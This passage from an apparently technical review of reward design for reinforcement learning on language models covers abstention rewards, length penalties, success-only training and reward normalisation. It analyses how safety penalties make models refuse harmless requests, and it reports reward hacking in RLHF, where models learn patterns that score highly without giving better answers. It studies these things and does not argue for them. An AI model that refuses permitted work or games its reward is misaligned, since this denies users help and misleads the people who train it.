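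Changing the reward for abstaining instead would also change the advantage of correct answers. Take a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, so that $\hat p$ = 0.25. With TruthRL's rewards, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.89. If abstaining earned 0.5 instead of 0, the group's mean and standard deviation would both rise, and that advantage would fall to 1.26. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points below TruthRL's. TIAR avoids this problem, but it makes no adjustment when a group contains no answers, so it can't get a model that has stopped answering altogether to start again.

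The measured difference between TIAR and TruthRL is very small. Pan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that include questions without a proper answer. The table gives unweighted averages over six of these datasets, one from each category.

| Model and method | Unnecessary abstentions, as a share of all abstentions | Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | Accuracy |
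|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TruthRL | 15.8% | 74.3% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1, TIAR | 15.4% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3, TruthRL | 17.5% | 90.7% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3, TIAR | 18.4% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

Each result comes from a single training run, and another language model judged the answers. In the detailed results, TIAR has the best or tied-for-best abstention score in two of the six categories with Llama and three with Qwen, fewer than the five claimed in the paper's abstract.

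Abstain-R1 penalises needless abstention rather than wrong answers. Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Always abstaining would earn an average reward between −0.61 and −0.40, depending on the explanations, so the reward discourages it. However, a wrong guess on an answerable question receives no penalty, so the reward does not encourage the model to admit that a question is too hard for it.

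They report that the model abstains and explains itself better than the original model on unanswerable questions, while still doing well on answerable ones. The method needs training data that identify which questions are unanswerable, whereas TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation need only a way to recognise correct answers and abstentions.

### Why does safety training cause needless refusals?

Safety training can produce the same imbalance. Suppose the reward is −H for a harmful answer, 1 for a helpful answer to a harmless request, and 0 for a refusal. If a request is harmful with probability $h$, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when $h < 1/(1+H)$. With H = 9, the model maximizes its expected reward by refusing any request that seems more than 10% likely to be harmful. If the training reward gives no credit for helpfulness, refusing has the higher expected reward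 even when the risk is tiny.

Shared weights can spread refusals further. Bottman and Oblomkov derived how updates on one kind of question affect the model's choice on another. Applied to refusals, their result is that training makes a harmless request more likely to be refused when

$$s\,W_{\text{harmful}}\,g_{\text{harmful}} > W_{\text{harmless}}\,g_{\text{harmless}} .$$

Here $g_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average reward gained by refusing a harmful request rather than answering it, and $g_{\text{harmless}}$ is the reward lost by refusing a harmless one. Each $W$ measures how many requests of one kind, harmful or harmless, still receive both answers and refusals, and $s$ measures how strongly updates carry over from harmful to harmless requests. A larger harm penalty increases the left-hand side. If the training data contain no harmless requests, the right-hand side is zero.

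Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover in code review, though not in safety refusals. Two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters judged whether programs were correct or buggy. A model earned a fixed reward for calling a program correct, even if it was buggy, and a larger reward for reporting a bug with an input that exposed it. The payment ratio in the table is the expected reward for reporting a bug in a buggy program, at the model's original success rate, divided by the reward for calling it correct.

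| Model and training | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen coder, ratio 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen coder, ratio 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Qwen coder, buggy programs only, ratio 1.25 | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5, before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5, ratio 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5, ratio 3 | 87% | 52% |

Raising the reward for finding bugs made both models report bugs in many correct programs. Training the Qwen model only on buggy programs made it call every program buggy within 30 steps. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that a safety dataset of only harmful requests could teach a model to refuse indiscriminately.

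Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, separates harm from helpfulness. It trains one model to predict a helpfulness reward $r$ and another to predict a harm cost $c$, and solves

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\mu\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big),$$

where $d$ is the permitted average cost. The weight $\mu$ on harm rises while the model exceeds this limit and falls when it is below the limit. Unlike a fixed penalty, the method doesn't keep pushing for more caution once the model is safe enough on average. But a model that refuses everything would also meet the limit, so the helpfulness reward still has to make needless refusals costly.

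Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI described in 2024, do this more directly. Developers specify what kind of response they want for each type of request, and a grader model checks whether the response fits. A refusal can earn a high score on a dangerous request and a low score on a harmless one that contains alarming words. The reward then depends on how well the grader distinguishes the two kinds of request.

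Abstain-R1 applies the same idea to factual questions by giving −1 for a needless "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov recount that earlier researchers found the opposite imbalance in mathematics, where reinforcement learning made models refuse unanswerable problems less often. Adding such problems to the training data, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals. In both cases, the training data need to include both questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer.

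### When does a reward for brevity go too far?

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so developers sometimes add a reward for brevity. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied why this can make a model reason too little. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on mathematics with GRPO and the reward

$$r=Y+\alpha Y\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)-\beta(1-Y)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

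plus a reward for correct formatting. Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning, and $L$ is the limit of 8,192 tokens. They set $\alpha$ to 0.3 in all the runs below and varied only $\beta$, which weights the length term on wrong answers.

| β | Accuracy on MATH-500 after 1,200 steps | Average length in tokens | First checkpoint marked as collapsed |
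|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 | none |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 | 1,000 |

Before training, the model scored 88.8% and used 5,553 tokens on average. Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed when the reasoning becomes shorter than a set minimum and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 steps. They conclude that length penalties on wrong answers are a primary cause of collapse, because all three runs with a non-zero $\beta$ collapsed.

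The published formula doesn't fit their explanation, which depends on long wrong answers receiving a larger penalty. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the formula gives a reward of −0.09 to a wrong answer with 800 tokens of reasoning and −0.002 to one with 8,000. It therefore penalises short wrong answers more, which should encourage longer ones. The runs with a larger $\beta$ collapsed later, which is consistent with this.

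The other length term, a bonus for short correct answers, may be the main cause of collapse. It was present in every run, including the one that collapsed with $\beta$ = 0. With this bonus, when all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO penalises those that are longer than average, even if they needed the extra reasoning. If a run with the bonus has a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of $\beta$, three out of three would collapse one time in eight. More runs would be needed to show that $\beta$ affects the chance of collapse.

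When all the answers in a group are wrong and have nearly the same length, even a tiny $\beta$ has a full-sized effect, because GRPO divides the small differences in reward by their standard deviation. Lee and colleagues also argue that the penalties can become infinitely large in such a group, but this division limits any advantage in a group of 16 to about 3.9.

Some of their other comparisons suggest that penalising length is risky. When they subtracted $0.3\,\ell/L$ from the reward of every answer, right or wrong, accuracy fell to 68.0% and the average length to 561 tokens. This reward penalises longer answers more whether they are wrong or correct, so the result doesn't show which of the two penalties caused the collapse.

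The proposed method, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers and adjusts the weight of that reward. The weight starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and falls by 5% at a time when accuracy drops by two percentage points or more. ACOER measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers and never drops below 512 tokens.

After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with answers averaging 2,134 tokens, 62% shorter than before training. Accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results come from one training run, and one of the two runs with a fixed brevity reward also remained stable. Training for accuracy alone shortened answers by 26% without lowering overall accuracy.

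## What is gained and lost by training on successes only?

A developer can avoid harmful penalties by discarding failed responses and training only on the ones that pass. This makes training simpler and usually more stable. However, a failed response takes as much computing time to generate as a successful one, and the model learns nothing from it.

### How success-only training works

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a method from 2023, repeats three steps, which Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*:

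1. Sample several responses to each prompt in a batch, usually from the current model.
2. Score the responses and keep those with the highest reward. With an automatic checker, these are normally the correct ones.
3. Fine-tune the current model to make the kept responses more likely, just as if a person had written them as examples.

STaR, from 2022, worked similarly but sampled only one answer per problem and restarted from the original pre-trained model in every round. For difficult problems, it put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. ReST, from 2023, alternated between sampling from the current model and using those samples to improve it. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) groups these methods with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the general name for training on outputs that pass a check.

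The check can require more than a correct answer. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about the weather by writing code, keeps at most two successful attempts per question, favoring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses. The model learns from these attempts and is not penalized for the rest. The 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit in 31.7% of its attempts, and the 27-billion-parameter model in 55.0%.

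Stricter checks discard more attempts. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) also rejects attempts in which an agent talks too much before its final answer or includes its private reasoning in its speech. Only 221 of 1,320 attempts passed in the first round.

### Why is it stable?

Without penalties, the objective has a ceiling, as explained earlier. It also has a definite target. Suppose the model that produced the samples, $\mu$, answers a prompt correctly with probability $q$, and let $\mu^{+}$ be its distribution over correct answers only. The objective is highest when the trained model matches $\mu^{+}$. For any policy $\pi$ that always answers correctly,

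$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu^{+}) + \ln\frac{1}{q}.$$

The first term on the right is zero when $\pi = \mu^{+}$, so the target is the always-correct policy closest to the old model. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities. The total divergence is only 0.69 if the old model was right half the time, or 2.3 if it was right one time in ten.

Le Roux and colleagues argue that a model trained only on successes has no failures to move away from, so it stays closer to the model that produced the samples and makes less progress before it needs new samples.

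A trainer has only a limited number of texts drawn from the distribution $\mu^{+}$. Repeated training on those texts can teach the model to reproduce them at the expense of everything else. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models forgot other skills severely when trained on samples drawn once from the starting model. Drawing new samples in each round reduced the forgetting.

Training on fresh samples from the model seems to protect it from forgetting, whether or not failures are penalized. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared four methods, with and without penalties, on fresh samples and on fixed data. The two that used fresh samples were GRPO, which penalizes failures, and REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which doesn't. Both preserved earlier skills better than the methods that used fixed data. They also gave better results on the new task and kept the model closer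 to its starting point. A developer who trains only on successes can therefore expect little forgetting if the samples are fresh.

### What do discarded failures cost?

When training uses only successes, a prompt contributes nothing unless at least one sampled answer passes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, four samples have about a 4% chance of including a correct answer, and 192 samples have an 85% chance. Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty and got no correct answers for five of them.

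GRPO learns nothing from such problems either. *R³L* (2026) reports that RAFT reached 88.4% on grade-school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model but only 43.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which produced few successes. GRPO did only slightly better with the smaller model, at about 47%, a figure inferred from the paper's reported improvement over GRPO.

The methods differ on prompts with both right and wrong answers. If one answer in eight is correct, success-only training uses only that answer, while GRPO uses all eight. The methods also weight prompts differently. If $c$ of $G$ answers are correct and success-only training gives each correct answer a weight of 1, their total weight is $c$. In GRPO, the advantages of the correct answers add up to $\sqrt{c(G-c)}$. The table shows these totals for $G = 16$.

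| Correct answers out of 16 | Total weight of successes, success-only | Total weight of successes, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 |

Most of the training answers therefore come from easy problems unless the developer limits the number of answers per prompt. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for training came from them.

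### How close does RAFT come to GRPO?

Xiong and colleagues compared several methods on about 860,000 mathematics problems, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They also tested RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping to RAFT. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
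| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a percentage point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then RAFT++'s entropy had fallen low, which fits the loss of variety found in other success-only runs. On Llama, raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy steadier and improved later results.

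Clipping was important even without penalties. When Xiong and colleagues added importance ratios to RAFT without clipping, it did worse than plain RAFT, so large ratios can disrupt success-only training.

"A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning: from Rejection Sampling to Reinforce" tests why GRPO works better than plain REINFORCE by training Llama with several modified versions of REINFORCE. Leaving out prompts whose answers were all wrong raised reward the most. Leaving out prompts whose answers were all right helped little on its own, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation made little difference. Reinforce-Rej, which leaves out both kinds of prompts, matched GRPO's accuracy while moving the model less from its starting point. The paper concludes that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts with only wrong answers.

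This is an argument against only some penalties. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 penalises every answer to a problem that the model cannot solve. Reinforce-Rej removes those penalties but still penalises wrong answers to problems that the model sometimes solves.

Another of their results doesn't fit the conclusion well. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point, which they interpret as a sign of instability. But subtracting the mean cancels the updates from prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, which are the prompts Reinforce-Rej leaves out, so it should have had the same benefit.

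The two versions differ on prompts with mixed results. With one correct answer out of four, subtracting the mean gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Reinforce-Rej keeps the rewards of 1 and −1, so it penalises the failures more heavily. Leaving prompts with zero advantage in the batch may also have made the average update smaller. The experiment used only one model, so it can't establish how much of GRPO's gain comes from ignoring prompts for which every answer is wrong.

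### Why did GRPO win by more in a smaller experiment?

Chaudhry found a much larger gap when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on at most 100 problems. Each problem consisted of a range of integers, a series of filters and transformations, and a final operation such as counting the results or finding their median. The main comparison used 73 problems that the starting model solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

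| Training on the 73 problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Successes only, one round | 66.9% |
| Successes only, three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Except for the starting model, these are averages over three runs. GRPO beat three rounds of success-only training by 7.7 percentage points, but penalties were not the only difference:

- GRPO drew new samples from the current model 300 times, compared with three times for success-only training.
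- It used 19,200 sampled answers, while success-only training had 14,016 to choose from.
- Its learning rate was five times as high.
- It made 300 updates, compared with an average of 1,963.
- It weighted each answer by comparing it with others to the same problem.

Differences in sample count and learning rate don't explain most of the gap. In another comparison, which matched both on the full set of 100 mixed problems, GRPO still led one round of success-only training by 9.2 points.

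Fresh samples probably explain part of the advantage. Training on successes only for three rounds instead of one raised accuracy by 3.2 points. However, running the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and Chaudhry added the three-round experiment after seeing the other test results.

GRPO gained most on hard problems, which the success-only training data largely lacked. On 100 hard test problems, the starting model scored 29.0%, and none of the one-round versions averaged above 29.7%. GRPO averaged 52.7% after training on the 73 problems. Limiting the number of answers kept per problem might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

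These results don't contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, who sampled from the current model at every iteration and had a far larger supply of problems. Their models had much less opportunity to memorise particular solutions.

### Does using fresh samples close the gap?

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to choose the one fully correct program from a list of two to five, without running any of them. Their version of RAFT drew new samples after every update. Both RAFT and GRPO made 781 updates and sampled 16 responses per prompt. The table shows average accuracy for the 14-billion-parameter model.

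| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 32.1% |
| RAFT, all correct responses | 51.2% |
| RAFT++ | 60.4% |
| RAFT, at most five correct responses per prompt | 67.2% |
| GRPO | 80.5% |

GRPO also beat the best version of RAFT by a similar margin with smaller models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RAFT scored 32.3%, barely better than choosing at random. With the larger models, RAFT's training reward stopped improving and sometimes fell, while GRPO's continued to rise.

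Limiting RAFT to five correct responses per prompt added 16 points but still left it 13 points behind GRPO. The limit reduces the influence of easy prompts, as GRPO does automatically. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from how the methods weight prompts rather than from penalties.

The penalties also made little difference when the wrong programs were nearly right. On lists where the wrong programs passed at least 70% of the tests, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% with RAFT and 66.8% with GRPO.

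### Which comparisons isolate the penalties?

A clean test would change only the negative advantages and keep the sampling, the weights on successes and the training settings the same. The closest experiment is the one described earlier, in which Deng, Ren and colleagues set GRPO's negative advantages to zero.

| Comparison with GRPO | GRPO's lead in percentage points | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
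| GRPO with negative advantages set to zero | 1.3 | Smaller total weight on the samples |
| RAFT++, Xiong and colleagues | 0.2 and 0.8 | Weighting of prompts |
| Best version of RAFT, Venkatkrishna and colleagues | 13.3 | Weighting of prompts, learning rate, KL penalty, extra length penalty in GRPO |
| Three rounds of success-only training, Chaudhry | 7.7 | Freshness and number of samples, number of updates, learning rate, weighting |

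The largest leads come from the comparisons where the most other things also differed, which suggests that penalties contribute less than those leads imply, at least in mathematics. The small gap between WAPO and the best alternative on mathematics problems also suggests this. But the gap was still large in the code experiment, which used fresh samples and equal numbers of updates, so penalties may help more on other tasks. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, and nobody has yet tried zeroing only the negative advantages on their task.

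### When does it make sense to train on successes only?

Success-only training suits tasks where the checker's approvals are reliable but its rejections are not. For example, a mathematics checker may reject a correct answer because it can't parse the format. Success-only training discards the answer, whereas GRPO may penalise the correct reasoning behind it. Success-only training doesn't suit the opposite case, described earlier, where only the rejections are reliable.

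Training on successes only is also useful when the samples come from other models, since penalties on such samples can grow without limit unless the algorithm restrains them. For example, the *OneReason Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2026) describes a system that recommends videos, products, advertisements and live streams. The team trained a specialist model for each of the four areas with GRPO, then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' successful recommendations.

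This generally worked better than training one model on all four areas with GRPO, especially when the system could recommend many items. For videos, the share of relevant items found among 64 recommendations rose from 0.14% to 0.24%. Results often improved little or not at all when only the first recommendation counted.

A third use of training on successes only is as a short first stage before reinforcement learning with penalties. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at the start, and its loss of variety became a problem only later. A developer could switch to GRPO once progress slows, preferably before entropy has fallen too far.

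Lower cost is a weaker argument for training on successes only. For the 14-billion-parameter code model, a training step cost about $13 with RAFT, which trains only on successes, and $37 with GRPO. But DPO, which also uses failures, cost only $7 per step, including data preparation, and scored about 74%, compared with 67% for RAFT.

Success-only training is a poor choice for long runs on hard problems, where successes are rare, because it discards most of the samples the developer paid to generate. A possible compromise is to keep the failures but give them less weight.

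## How do normalising and clipping rewards limit penalties?

A developer who keeps the failed responses can reduce their penalties by changing the rewards before the algorithm computes advantages. The usual options are to rescale the rewards, clip them, or pass them through a function with a limited range. Because an advantage compares one reward with others, changing one response's reward can also change the advantages of the other responses.

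### Rescaling reward-model scores

A reward model's scores have no natural zero or unit, so RLHF software often rescales them. Centring subtracts a mean from every score, which is a constant shift like those discussed earlier. Many projects also divide by a standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model before training began, while others keep a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ during training and use $(r-\mu)/s$. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes an open-source training package that normalises the rewards and then the advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead uses "normalization" to mean fitting all rewards between 0 and 1.

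Dividing by $s$ doesn't make a severe penalty milder compared with other rewards. If $s$ is 2, scores of −10 and −1 become −5 and −0.5, and the first is still ten times the second. The division does change the balance between the score and the KL penalty:

$$\frac{r}{s}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{1}{s}\Big(r-s\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big).$$

If the software also normalises the advantages, the factor $1/s$ in front largely cancels, leaving a KL penalty that is $s$ times as strong.

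Clipping rewards limits severe penalties. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports early tests of scaling and clipping rewards in PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter chat model. With plain PPO, the model learned patterns that earned abnormally high scores from the reward model without improving the answers. Scaling the rewards made little difference. Looser clipping let the model reach a higher reward, but this is weak evidence for looser clipping because the model could raise its reward without giving better answers.

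When rewards are already 1 or 0, there is less reason to rescale them. *VinePPO* (2024) left them unchanged and found that giving truncated answers a reward of −1 did not improve performance.

### Do bounded rewards work better?

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transforms by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

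$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response. PAR averages this over several reference responses, although one turned out to be enough.

The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, after a correction for length.

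| Reward used in training | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Capped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Scaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The transforms kept the model good for much longer but hardly changed its peak quality. A developer who tested checkpoints often could therefore have stopped the raw-score run before it got worse and had a model about as good. When training continued for a second pass, the model also got worse with min-max scaling, but not with PAR.

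The cap probably failed because it was tied to the running mean, which rose as the model found ways to score higher. The sigmoid's limits are fixed, but scores need to be centred near zero, where it is steepest. If a reward model's typical scores were around 7, the sigmoid would turn 6 and 8 into 0.9975 and 0.9997, almost erasing the difference between them. The sigmoid did much worse without a reference score to centre the rewards.

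These runs failed because rewards were too high, so they provide little evidence about penalties. Fu and colleagues found that a ceiling alone reduced the problem, but they did not test a floor alone. The closest comparison is between PAR, which has both, and the log-sigmoid, which has only a ceiling. For a score ten points below the reference, the log-sigmoid gives a reward of about −10 and PAR gives 0.00005. PAR was more stable, but the two methods also use different reference scores, so the floor may not explain the difference.

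The paper proves that the sigmoid gives the lowest-variance update among rewards with the same average, such as a random reward that is 1 with probability $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ and 0 otherwise. Caps and min–max scaling have different averages, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

GRPO showed no such reward hacking in their tests. Its group normalisation cancels any scaling or shift applied to all the rewards in a group, so only nonlinear transforms such as PAR can affect training.

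### How does one very low reward affect a group?

Group normalisation already limits the size of a penalty. In a group of $G$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. But a very low reward also lowers the group's mean, which can give other failed responses positive advantages.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem. Two are correct and score 1, five are wrong and score 0, and the length limit cuts off the last one, which receives the fixed reward of −10 that some RLHF projects use. The mean reward is −1 and the standard deviation is 3.43. The table compares the resulting advantages with those produced by three ways of limiting the penalty.

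| Treatment of the rewards | Each correct answer | Each ordinary wrong answer | Truncated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.58 | +0.29 | −2.63 |
| Sigmoid, with a reference score of 0 | +1.12 | +0.02 | −2.35 |
| Penalty capped at −1 | +1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |
| Truncated answer scores 0 like the others | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Without a cap, the five ordinary wrong answers have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely. Their advantages total 1.46, compared with 1.17 for the two correct answers. Capping the penalty at −1 makes the ordinary wrong answers' advantages negative, and the truncated answer still receives by far the largest penalty.

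The mean causes this problem, so omitting the division by the standard deviation doesn't help. The advantages would then be +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an ordinary wrong answer and −9 for the penalised one. In this group, any special penalty larger than 2 makes the total reward negative, so an ordinary wrong answer scores above the mean. A harsher penalty also makes correct and ordinary wrong answers harder to tell apart when the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. With −100 instead of −10, a correct answer would get +0.40 and a wrong one +0.37.

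### What does a cap discard?

Clipping rewards at a lower limit removes the differences between rewards below it. With a limit of −1, scores of −2 and −10 both become −1, so the model gets no extra reward for improving an answer from −10 to −2. If every response in a GRPO group scores below the limit, all their advantages are zero. A sigmoid preserves the order of the rewards. If half the group scores 5 below the reference and half scores 10 below it, the transformed rewards differ by less than 0.01, but group normalisation still produces advantages of +1 and −1.

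Capping can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. In the earlier example, a model earns 1 for a helpful answer, 0 for a refusal and −H for a harmful answer. With H = 10, answering earns more than refusing on average only if the risk of harm is below about 9%. Capping the penalty at −1 raises that limit to 50%. A cap is therefore reasonable when the size of the penalty was arbitrary, as it usually is for truncated text, but risky when the size reflects how much harm an answer could do.

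*Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a cap with graded penalties. The method multiplies rewards of 1 and −1 by a factor that depends on how much each response would change the model in a new direction, compared with the other responses in its group. Wrong answers that resemble correct ones in this respect get a milder penalty. The trainer then limits all rewards to between −3 and 3 and normalises them within each group.

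Even with this cap, a wrong answer can get a positive advantage if its reward is above the group mean. Suppose a group contains one correct answer at 1, three near misses at −1 and four failures at −3. The mean is −1.75, so each near miss is 0.75 above it and gets an advantage of +0.54 after division by the standard deviation. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the method solved 20.1% of AIME 2025 problems on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for GRPO and 17.5% for the next best method. Liang, Lu and colleagues report no run without the cap, so the cap's contribution to this result is unknown.

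### Very easy and very hard prompts

Dividing by a group's standard deviation strengthens the reinforcement of a rare success on a very hard prompt and the penalty for a rare failure on a very easy one. The effect can be much larger when the trainer uses the standard deviation of a whole batch. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 128 prompts, for a batch of 1,024. If 1% of those answers were wrong, normalising across the batch would give each wrong answer an advantage of about −10. If only one were wrong, its advantage would be about −32.

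Their experiments fit this calculation. On easy problems, the standard deviation of the rewards soon became small, and training was more stable and accurate without dividing by it. On hard problems, where the rewards stayed more varied, omitting the division made little difference.

### Should the comparison use the group or the batch?

A batch-wide mean compares answers to different problems. If half of all answers in a batch are correct, every wrong answer gets −1, including all eight answers to a problem that the model can't solve. With a group mean, those eight answers would get 0. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on rewards of 1 and 0. Group normalisation gave steadier training and higher final accuracy than batch normalisation, which often made performance collapse when the batch was unbalanced.

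They also report that batch normalisation worked well again once they changed the rewards to 1 and −1, and conclude that it is sensitive to the reward scale. But their formula, like GRPO's, gives the same advantages on both scales, so the improvement must have come from chance variation between runs or from some part of the training that the formula leaves out.

The best results came from subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the batch's standard deviation is larger and so keeps updates smaller. This is usually true, because

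$$\sigma_{\text{batch}}^2=\text{average of }\sigma_{\text{group}}^2+\text{variance of the group means}.$$

Suppose the model always solves half the other prompts and never solves the rest. The batch's standard deviation is then about 0.5, and a single failure in a group of eight gets −1.75 instead of −2.65. But if 118 of the 128 groups are entirely correct and the other ten contain one failure each, the standard deviation is 0.098 and each failure gets −8.9. The combined method did better on both easy and hard training problems, but oversized penalties are still a risk when a model already solves nearly everything.

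### What should happen when every answer fails?

A group of identical rewards has no effect under GRPO. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on 500 MATH problems of medium difficulty and found that 28% to 45% of groups had identical rewards, with the highest share for the smallest model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the answers were all wrong in about 25% of groups and all right in 15%.

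Giving every answer in an all-wrong group the same penalty restores an update, but it may contain little information. Let $q$ be the model's chance of solving the problem. Since the average gradient of the log-probability is zero, the average effect of a penalty of size $a$ on a wrong answer is

$$-a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid y\text{ wrong}\big]=a\,\frac{q}{1-q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid y\text{ correct}\big].$$

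If $q$ is 30%, the penalty pushes towards correct answers, on average, 43% as hard as reinforcing a correct answer with the same weight. If $q$ is 1%, the figure is only 1%. If $q$ is zero, the average push is zero and each update only moves probability between wrong answers.

He and colleagues' adaptive virtual sample policy optimisation (AVSPO) adds imaginary rewards to uniform groups, in which the answers are all wrong or all right. These rewards change the group's mean and standard deviation, but they have no text for the model to learn. They are slightly above 0 for an all-wrong group and below 1 for an all-right one. AVSPO adds them only when the share of uniform groups in a batch exceeds a threshold that adapts during training. If 55% of groups are uniform, it adds six imaginary rewards to each uniform group. In a group of eight real answers, each answer then gets an advantage of −0.73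 if all are wrong or +0.73 if all are right.

The highest imaginary reward in an all-wrong group is only 0.1, but normalisation cancels out its size, so setting it low doesn't reduce the penalties. The −0.73 penalty in this group is almost twice the penalty for a wrong answer in a group with one success (−0.38).

In five runs per method with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 58.6% with GRPO, 63.2% when AVSPO treated only all-wrong groups, 60.8% when it treated only all-right groups, and 67.2% with both. They also compared AVSPO with discarding uniform groups and with the approach used in DAPO, which samples more answers to replace them:

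| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | Grade-school problems | Cost of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8% | 86.3% | – |
| GRPO | 65.0% | 65.3% | 1.0 |
| Discard uniform groups | 67.1% | 66.2% | 1.0 |
| Replace uniform groups | 68.3% | 65.8% | 1.8 |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 69.7% | 1.0 |

AVSPO did best among the training methods, but all of them made the model much worse at grade-school problems. Something else was evidently wrong with these runs, so AVSPO's lead might not hold for a training recipe that works.

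He and colleagues also report that across 245 runs, the share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both the share of uniform groups and final accuracy, so the correlation doesn't establish that uniform groups lowered accuracy.

### Graded penalties for all-wrong groups

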